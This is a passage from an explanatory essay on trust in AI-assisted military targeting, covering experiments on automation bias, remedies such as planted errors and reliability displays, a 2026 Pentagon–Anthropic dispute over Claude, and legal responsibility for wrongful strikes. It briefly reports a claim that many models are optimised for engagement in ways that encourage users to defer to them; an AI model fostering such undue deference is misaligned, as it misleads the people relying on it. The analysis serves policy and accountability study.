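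The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, to check what the questionnaire measured. They found four groups. One was about whether the machine followed the plan and worked, another about whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third about how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but these counted in the opposite direction from what was expected. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and partly blame confusing questions that asked about two things at once.

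The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, a small sample for this method. Some soldiers answered several times, and repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from different people.

The live-fire trials could have shown whether trust followed performance, because the researchers assigned the 18 drone users to three groups whose drones would succeed to different degrees. If the soldiers were judging the drones well, those with the worst drone should have ended up trusting it least. But the trial ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users aligned its weapon and completed a round of practice.

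The breakdowns are useful evidence about these machines, and a sensible soldier would expect less of them afterwards. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report whether the soldiers' expectations fell, because their article describes the methods and the team was still analysing the data. Even a completed trial would have tested only part of appropriate trust, because the drones dropped training rounds on static targets and nobody had to decide whether the machine had found a combatant or a civilian.

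A trust score of four out of five also can't be compared directly with a drone's hit rate. Researchers could instead ask each soldier how many of the next ten drops will hit. If the soldiers expect eight on average and only six hit, they overestimate the drone by 20 percentage points. Asking this before and after a breakdown or a change of weather would show whether their expectations change with the drone's performance.

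The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published a CaTE guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice in April 2025. An online research log, *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), describes it as a set of recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. The guidebook rightly emphasises both system trustworthiness and operator trust, but the Army's measure of operator trust was still unfinished that year.

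### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Designers have several ways to discourage people from trusting a machine too much, but few experiments have tried them on anything like targeting.

#### Showing how reliable the advice is

This remedy has some direct support. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave participants a simulated infantry task in which an aid helped them tell friendly soldiers from enemies. Much like the Patriot's identification equipment, the aid labelled a soldier "unknown" if it received no friendly reply. Participants who were told the label's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to guess it.

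Up-to-date information about a system's confidence may help operators more than a single average of its reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. A low confidence score helps little, however, if the person has no better information. In an office-like task, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores improved people's trust but not their final decisions.

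The most useful figure for the analyst would be a record of similar cases, such as "28 of the last 40 flags in woodland were right". That is 70%, but with only 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The display should show the number of cases as well as the percentage, so that she can tell a well-tested figure from a guess.

#### Giving information instead of a recommendation

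Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulation in which people matched friendly weapons to enemy targets under time pressure. When generally reliable software made a mistake, participants' accuracy fell more if the software had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. This result supports showing an analyst the image and the sources before a ranking. The experiment had only 18 participants, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

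#### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

In an experiment on choosing healthier meals, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made some participants either decide before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the suggestion, although people liked them less.

Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also gave a first answer before they heard any advice. Because all of them did so, the experiments cannot show whether it helped. It was not enough in the drone simulation, where participants reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed.

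The method is also awkward to apply in targeting, because an analyst often looks at a lorry only because the software flagged it. The software could hide its label and mix the flagged image with unflagged ones. The analyst would have to look at more images, but she would give her first answer before seeing the software's label.

#### Requiring an independent check

Calculations favour independent checks, but participants in the aircraft and drone experiments could not consult another source. A closer comparison is breast screening in many European programs, where two radiologists read each scan, often without the second knowing the first's opinion. Independent checks depend on commanders continuing to require them when work piles up, and the reported relaxation of Israel's rule on confirming Lavender predictions shows that they may not.

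#### Explaining the advice

The evidence for explanations is poor, although they are popular with designers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI help with judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. A targeting display that highlights the long tubes on a lorry might likewise make an operator more likely to accept the AI's label, even when the tubes are pipes. An explanation that also showed evidence against the label, such as tractor tracks leading to the lorry, might work better, but that would need testing.

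#### Practising with failures and planting errors

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis. Explaining a failure in a classroom is probably less effective than letting trainees experience one.

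Forces could continue this practice on duty by planting known errors among the real proposals, as airports do when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans. This would counter people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

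Suppose 1,000 proposals contain ten wrong ones, and supervisors add 20 that they know to be wrong. The analyst then meets an error about once in every 34 proposals instead of once in every 100. Supervisors can also use the planted errors to measure her performance, but they need roughly 60, or three such batches, to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points. They must also vary the planted errors, because an analyst who learns to spot them may still miss real ones.

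#### How the evidence compares

| Remedy | Evidence from simulated targeting | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Showing reliability | Helped people judge when to shoot | Helped pilots, but did not improve decisions in an office-like task |
| Information without a recommendation | Reduced the damage from wrong advice | Not compared here |
| Deciding first | Used, but without a comparison group | Reduced overreliance |
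| Independent check | Not tried in the aircraft and drone experiments | Routine in breast screening |
| Explanations | None among these studies | Increased acceptance of right and wrong advice |
| Practice with failures, planted errors | None among these studies | Increased checking |

None of these studies used serving operators in a real targeting cell. Still, a force choosing now has better reasons to show operators how reliable the system is under current conditions and to plant errors than to pay for more persuasive explanations. Planting errors also lets the force test whether the method works on its own analysts.

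### Language models in targeting

The 2024 manual's exclusion of generative AI became more important as US forces began to use language models in targeting. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed over how the military could use Claude.

Anthropic insisted that the military not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced models were not reliable enough to power such weapons. He did not object to the weapons in all circumstances, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

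The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. After Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

Each side had a reasonable point. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. But a rule that allows every lawful use doesn't establish whether the model is good enough for a particular one. Anthropic's argument about reliability addressed that question for autonomous weapons, where it set a limit, but the limit still permitted decision support. The dispute therefore did not settle what evidence a force should have before an analyst relies on a model's summary of a target.

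Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's work on geopolitics, and Dorsey argue that such "red lines" set a low bar because they draw attention away from software that already helps people choose targets. They also argue that companies test models mainly to compare them with competitors' models or to show what they can do in static conditions. The tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

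Shoker and Dorsey want testers to evaluate the model together with the data, the display, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A company could thoroughly test a model in isolation and still not learn whether tired analysts defer to it, whether they lose skills they no longer practise, or whether a junior officer would dare to contradict it. They add that many models are optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to them.

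An example shows how much a test of the model alone could miss. Suppose a model summarises the intelligence on 1,000 proposed targets, and 50 of the files contain a report that should rule the target out. The model mentions that report in 45 summaries and leaves it out of five:

| Working conditions | Share of the 45 warnings that analysts act on | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, and superiors who welcome a refusal | 80% | 9 + 5 = 14 |
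| A rush, and superiors who want more targets | 40% | 27 + 5 = 32 |

The model would score 90% on a test in both cases, although more than twice as many wrong targets get through in the second. If the model mentioned all 50 reports and analysts acted on the same share of them, 10 wrong targets would still get through in the first case and 30 in the second.

Testing the model alone is still worthwhile, since a model that omits important reports in a laboratory is unlikely to do better in a war. A full test is also expensive, and an update could make the results out of date within weeks. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law, but they do not specify how large or realistic a test must be.

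A force could start with an exercise that replays a past day of targeting for which investigators have since established the facts. Some teams would work with the model and others without it, at the pace of the original day and under officers of the usual rank. Testers would count the wrong targets each team put forward and the correct ones it rejected. They could repeat a shorter version after every major update to the model.

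## Responsibility when a reasonable operator is wrong

Testing and training make mistakes rarer, but an operator who does everything properly may still help to kill a civilian. Courts and military investigators should judge her decision by what she knew, or could reasonably have found out, when she made it. An error that looks obvious afterwards may have been reasonable at the time, and a reasonable error is usually not a crime.

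### From the Rendulic case to the reasonable commander

Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose army retreated from Finland into northern Norway in 1944. He ordered his troops to destroy all the houses in the region and forcibly remove the residents. At his trial he argued that he had needed to slow a Soviet advance, although the advance never came. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge. The judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and ruled that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal.

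Rendulic may not have deserved the benefit of the rule. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarises a study by historians, lawyers and ethicists, which found that he had thought some destruction necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The Nazi official who governed Norway proposed the wider devastation, and Hitler approved it. The judges seem to have accepted Rendulic's account at face value. Even so, the study treats the rule as firmly established, and the rule underlies the modern standard of the reasonable commander.

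Under that standard, a mistake must be both honest and reasonable. An operator may honestly believe that targeting software never makes mistakes, but that belief is unreasonable. The Lieber Institute article adds that attackers act unreasonably if they make a mistake because they failed to check the information available to them.

Criminal law may be more lenient. Under Article 32(1) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), a mistake of fact excuses a defendant if it negates the mental element of the crime. The provision does not mention reasonableness. The Lieber Institute article argues that the court should require it anyway, so that defendants can't benefit from deliberately avoiding the facts. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* cites the opposite approach in the English Morgan case, where an honest mistake excluded guilt whether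 or not it was reasonable. Under that approach, an operator's careless mistake could breach the law of war without making her criminally liable.

### When relying on a machine is reasonable

Sari includes assessing the reliability of information in the duty to verify a target. An operator who relies on software should therefore know how often it is wrong in the current conditions, what it tends to mistake for a target, and what its failures look like. The operator also has to consider whether another check is feasible.

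Suppose the software's flags are right 70% of the time in woodland, and an independent source confirms 95% of true targets and 20% of false ones. If that source confirms a flag, the chance the target is wrong falls from 30% to about 8%. An operator who could have consulted the source but attacks without doing so accepts almost four times the risk. If there was no time to consult it, she can't be blamed for skipping the check, but she still has to ask whether a 30% chance of error leaves too much doubt to attack.

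Her knowledge matters as much as the figures. If her superiors told her the software was 95% accurate and she had no reason to doubt them, relying on that figure may have been reasonable, even if it came from tests in a desert. It would not have been reasonable if she knew where the tests had taken place, or had seen the software mistake pipe for launchers three times that week.

It is harder to say what information was "available" when people in a large organisation know different things. The planners of the Minab strike would not have seen the analyst's 2019 note about the site. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing Reuters, reports that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A planner could reasonably have missed the note, but it is much harder to excuse everyone involved for not looking up the building. Sarah Yager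 of Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), said the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

### One wrong strike, three operators

Suppose the lorry beside the farmhouse was carrying pipe, and the strike killed the farmer who drove it. The software had flagged the lorry as a launcher, the operator had endorsed the flag, and her commander had authorised the strike. Who has to answer for the death depends on what happened between the flag and the strike:

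| What happened | The operator | Her superiors | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| She made every feasible check, and the evidence misled her. | No crime | No crime, unless they knew something she did not | Disputed |
| She skipped an available check. | Possibly a crime if she knew the risk was substantial, otherwise a disciplinary matter | Possibly liable if they had reason to know of a crime and did nothing | Responsible |
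| Her superiors gave her no means of checking. | Usually no crime | Possibly liable for their own decisions | Responsible if the force could feasibly have checked |

#### She checked and was misled

In this version she asks for another drone pass. It shows scorch marks left by a bonfire, and an informant with a good record reports rockets in the grove. Her mistake is honest and reasonable, so she has committed no crime.

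Lawyers disagree about whether the state has still broken the rule of distinction. It has if the rule forbids all attacks on civilians, even unintentional ones. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds modest support for the view that the rule covers only intentional attacks. She cites a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a 2017 British court ruling, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. States with large armed forces have an interest in this view, but she found no clear state practice against it.

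Pacholska gives the example of villagers who flee towards a military base at night, carrying machetes for protection. A defensive weapon flags them as a threat, human sentries wrongly confirm that they are hostile, and the commander opens fire. She argues that the attack may not breach the law if no further precautions were feasible. If the weapon fires without any confirmation, the commander has failed to take a feasible precaution, and the state is responsible for his decision to use it that way.

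#### She skipped an available check

In this case, a drone is available to check the target, but the operator approves the system's flag at once because she has a quota to meet. The state has breached its duty to take precautions, and it is responsible whatever she was thinking. Her own guilt depends on whether she knew the risk was substantial and whether recklessness is enough for the crime. If she was unaware of the risk, she was negligent. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Crootof quotes in *War Torts* (2016), says failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment.

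Her commander may be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, which covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. In the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, the US Supreme Court reasoned that the law of war depends on commanders controlling their troops (ICRC casebook). International tribunals have since asked whether a superior had information "sufficiently alarming" to justify further inquiry (Case Matrix Network). A log showing that operators endorsed hundreds of flags without opening any sources might well meet that standard.

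Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the operator was only negligent, a prosecutor would have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, for example by authorising the strike knowing that nobody had checked the target. The software can't count as the guilty subordinate either, because the doctrine was made for people whom a commander can discipline.

#### Nobody gave her a means of checking

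In the last version, the screen shows only a marker and a score. The operator can't open the sources, ask for a drone or delay the strike. She is in a similar position to the operator in Villar's argument, who approves a target profile without the context needed to judge it.

The judges who acquitted Rendulic on the destruction charge also said, in a passage reproduced by the ICRC, that a subordinate lacks criminal intent if she did not know that an order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know. This would not protect an operator who could see a playground on her screen, or who knew that most of the flags were wrong.

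The operator's superiors can't defend themselves by saying that she had no feasible way to check. They decided what she would see and how long she would have, and the duty to verify also applies to the people who planned the attack. If the brigade had drones to spare, it could feasibly have verified the target. If nobody could have verified it, the rule on doubt might still have prohibited the attack.

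### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by machines that learn. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, applies it both to an algorithm that carries out an attack and to a person who relies on one. The argument has four premises:

1. When an attack wrongly kills civilians, somebody should answer for it in criminal law.
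2. A war crime requires a guilty mind, which normally means intent and knowledge.
3. The operator believed the machine, so she had no guilty mind.
4. Nobody else had one either, because the commander did not choose the particular target and the designers did not launch the attack.

If all four are true, nobody is criminally responsible for a death that somebody should answer for.

#### Whether somebody should always answer

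The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejects the idea that every wrongful death needs a culprit. A soldier who genuinely mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no crime today, and Heller thinks autonomous weapons would create a problem only if they widened this existing accountability gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, and that armed forces too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they choose targets. She also doubts that anyone can tell whether autonomous weapons would widen the gap, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors.

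Even with good statistics, "larger" could refer to the number of wrong attacks with no culprit or to their share of all wrong attacks. Suppose people working without AI make 40 wrong attacks in 1,000, and ten of those 40 are crimes. With AI they make 15, and none is a crime. The number with no culprit falls from 30 to 15, but the share rises from 75% to 100%. Heller would reasonably point out that 25 fewer attacks went wrong. A critic could answer that the improvement may not last if nobody fears punishment for letting the software get worse.

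#### Whether anybody else is to blame

Commanders are the most obvious people to hold responsible for a machine's mistake. Pacholska argues that commanders can lawfully use an autonomous weapon only if they can foresee that it will engage only lawful targets. If they can't, the wrongful act is the decision to activate it. This argument works well for the anti-radar munition over a town, but less well if reviewers approved the weapon, the commander used it exactly as tested, and it still malfunctioned.

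Developers are harder to prosecute. Bo asks whether programmers, or the officials who review new weapons, could be guilty of war crimes, and leaves the question open. Years may pass between writing the code and the attack, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. That would be easier to show if the developer had hidden a known fault than if they had missed the fault.

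A state that breaches a legal obligation can be responsible even if no one had a guilty mind. This matters a great deal to survivors who want compensation or an official admission. It doesn't satisfy people who think an individual should be punished, and it gives no remedy for a reasonable mistake that breaches no rule.

The gap is therefore narrower than the argument suggests, but part of it remains where many people each make a small error. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions, not a single catastrophic one. Each person in such a chain can blame somebody else's estimate or database. This also happens without AI, but software adds developers, data labellers and testers to the chain. It is uncertain how courts would treat such cases, since Bo, writing in 2025, knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an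 autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting system.

### How far recklessness is enough for guilt

The claim that an operator lacked a guilty mind because she believed the machine's output is weakest when she knew the output might well be wrong. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on the crime and the court.

Additional Protocol I makes some attacks on civilians grave breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary defines this to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same view in its judgment against Galić. In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran applied a similar standard when it found that the United States had attacked the school in Minab while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to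 The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

Article 30 of the ICC's statute sets a stricter standard for conviction, generally requiring intent and knowledge. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) reports that in the Katanga case the court declined to extend guilt to people who merely foresee and accept a risk. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) disputes the claim that the tribunals' judgments made recklessness sufficient for guilt under customary law.

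One court could therefore convict an operator whom another would acquit. The Minab finding may never come before either kind of court. The UN mission can't bring criminal cases, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA notes in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), and neither the United States nor Iran had joined the ICC at the time of the strike. Hindustan Times reports that the mission's findings could still support later cases.

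A fair definition of recklessness requires that the risk be unjustified as well as known. The ICRC's commentary describes a reckless person as one who "accepts the possibility" of a result without being certain of it. Read literally, this would cover the operator who made every feasible check and knew that an 8% chance of error remained. The clearest sign that a risk was unjustified is that somebody chose to skip a feasible check.

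Over many attacks, a known risk of error could also amount to knowledge that errors will occur. Suppose a commander knows that 10% of the software's proposals are wrong, and approves 100 attacks without checking any of them. The chance that all 100 are right is less than one in 30,000. He does not know which attacks will be wrong, but he knows that about ten probably will be. A prosecutor could argue that this knowledge meets even the ICC's test, which treats people as intending a consequence if they know that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

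On its own, the argument would make every long campaign a crime, since even a careful force with a 1% error rate would expect ten wrong attacks in 1,000. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. The argument becomes persuasive only if the commander knew that feasible checks would have removed most of the errors and chose not to require them.

### Blaming the nearest person

People also worry that courts and armed forces will blame operators for failures they could not have prevented. Bo cites research on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying but investigators still held pilots responsible for accidents. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and protects the system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

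This could become more common as people move from choosing targets to supervising software. Bo expects prosecutors to rely more on omissions, such as a failure to supervise a system or stop an attack. It is fair to blame someone for an omission only if they could have acted. Almost any supervisor with four seconds and no view of the target would fail to stop the attack.

Pacholska similarly thinks it would be unfair to try a commander in a military court if a complex weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in the conditions it was tested for. She suggests that future weapons able to change their own rules could legally count as agents of the state, which would make the state directly responsible for them. This would protect the commander and help victims, but it would do little to prevent another accident if the officials who bought or approved the weapon had no reason to fear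 an investigation.

Responsibility should fall on whoever could have created the conditions for a sound decision. Procurement officials can demand test results for the terrain where the force will fight. Designers can show operators which sources led the system to flag a target. The commander who sets the number of targets also determines how long people have to review each one, and senior officers decide whether refusing a target will harm an analyst's career.

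Minab shows why these duties need clear owners. Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to find stale intelligence, while Palantir said this was not its job. People familiar with the contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government kept primary responsibility for data quality, but that users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract. Officials said a civilian harm specialist was absent partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve those teams in planning. An operator could not have reversed either decision. Amnesty International USA has called for the US investigation to examine the use of AI, the intelligence and the precautions taken, and for the Pentagon to restore its programmes for reducing civilian harm.

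None of this excuses an operator who ignores the means she has to check a target. She has to open the sources, take warnings seriously and refuse an attack she can see is unlawful. If she has no way to check a target, she should report that before anyone acts on her approval. Her superiors will then know about the risk and will find it much harder to blame her if they go ahead.
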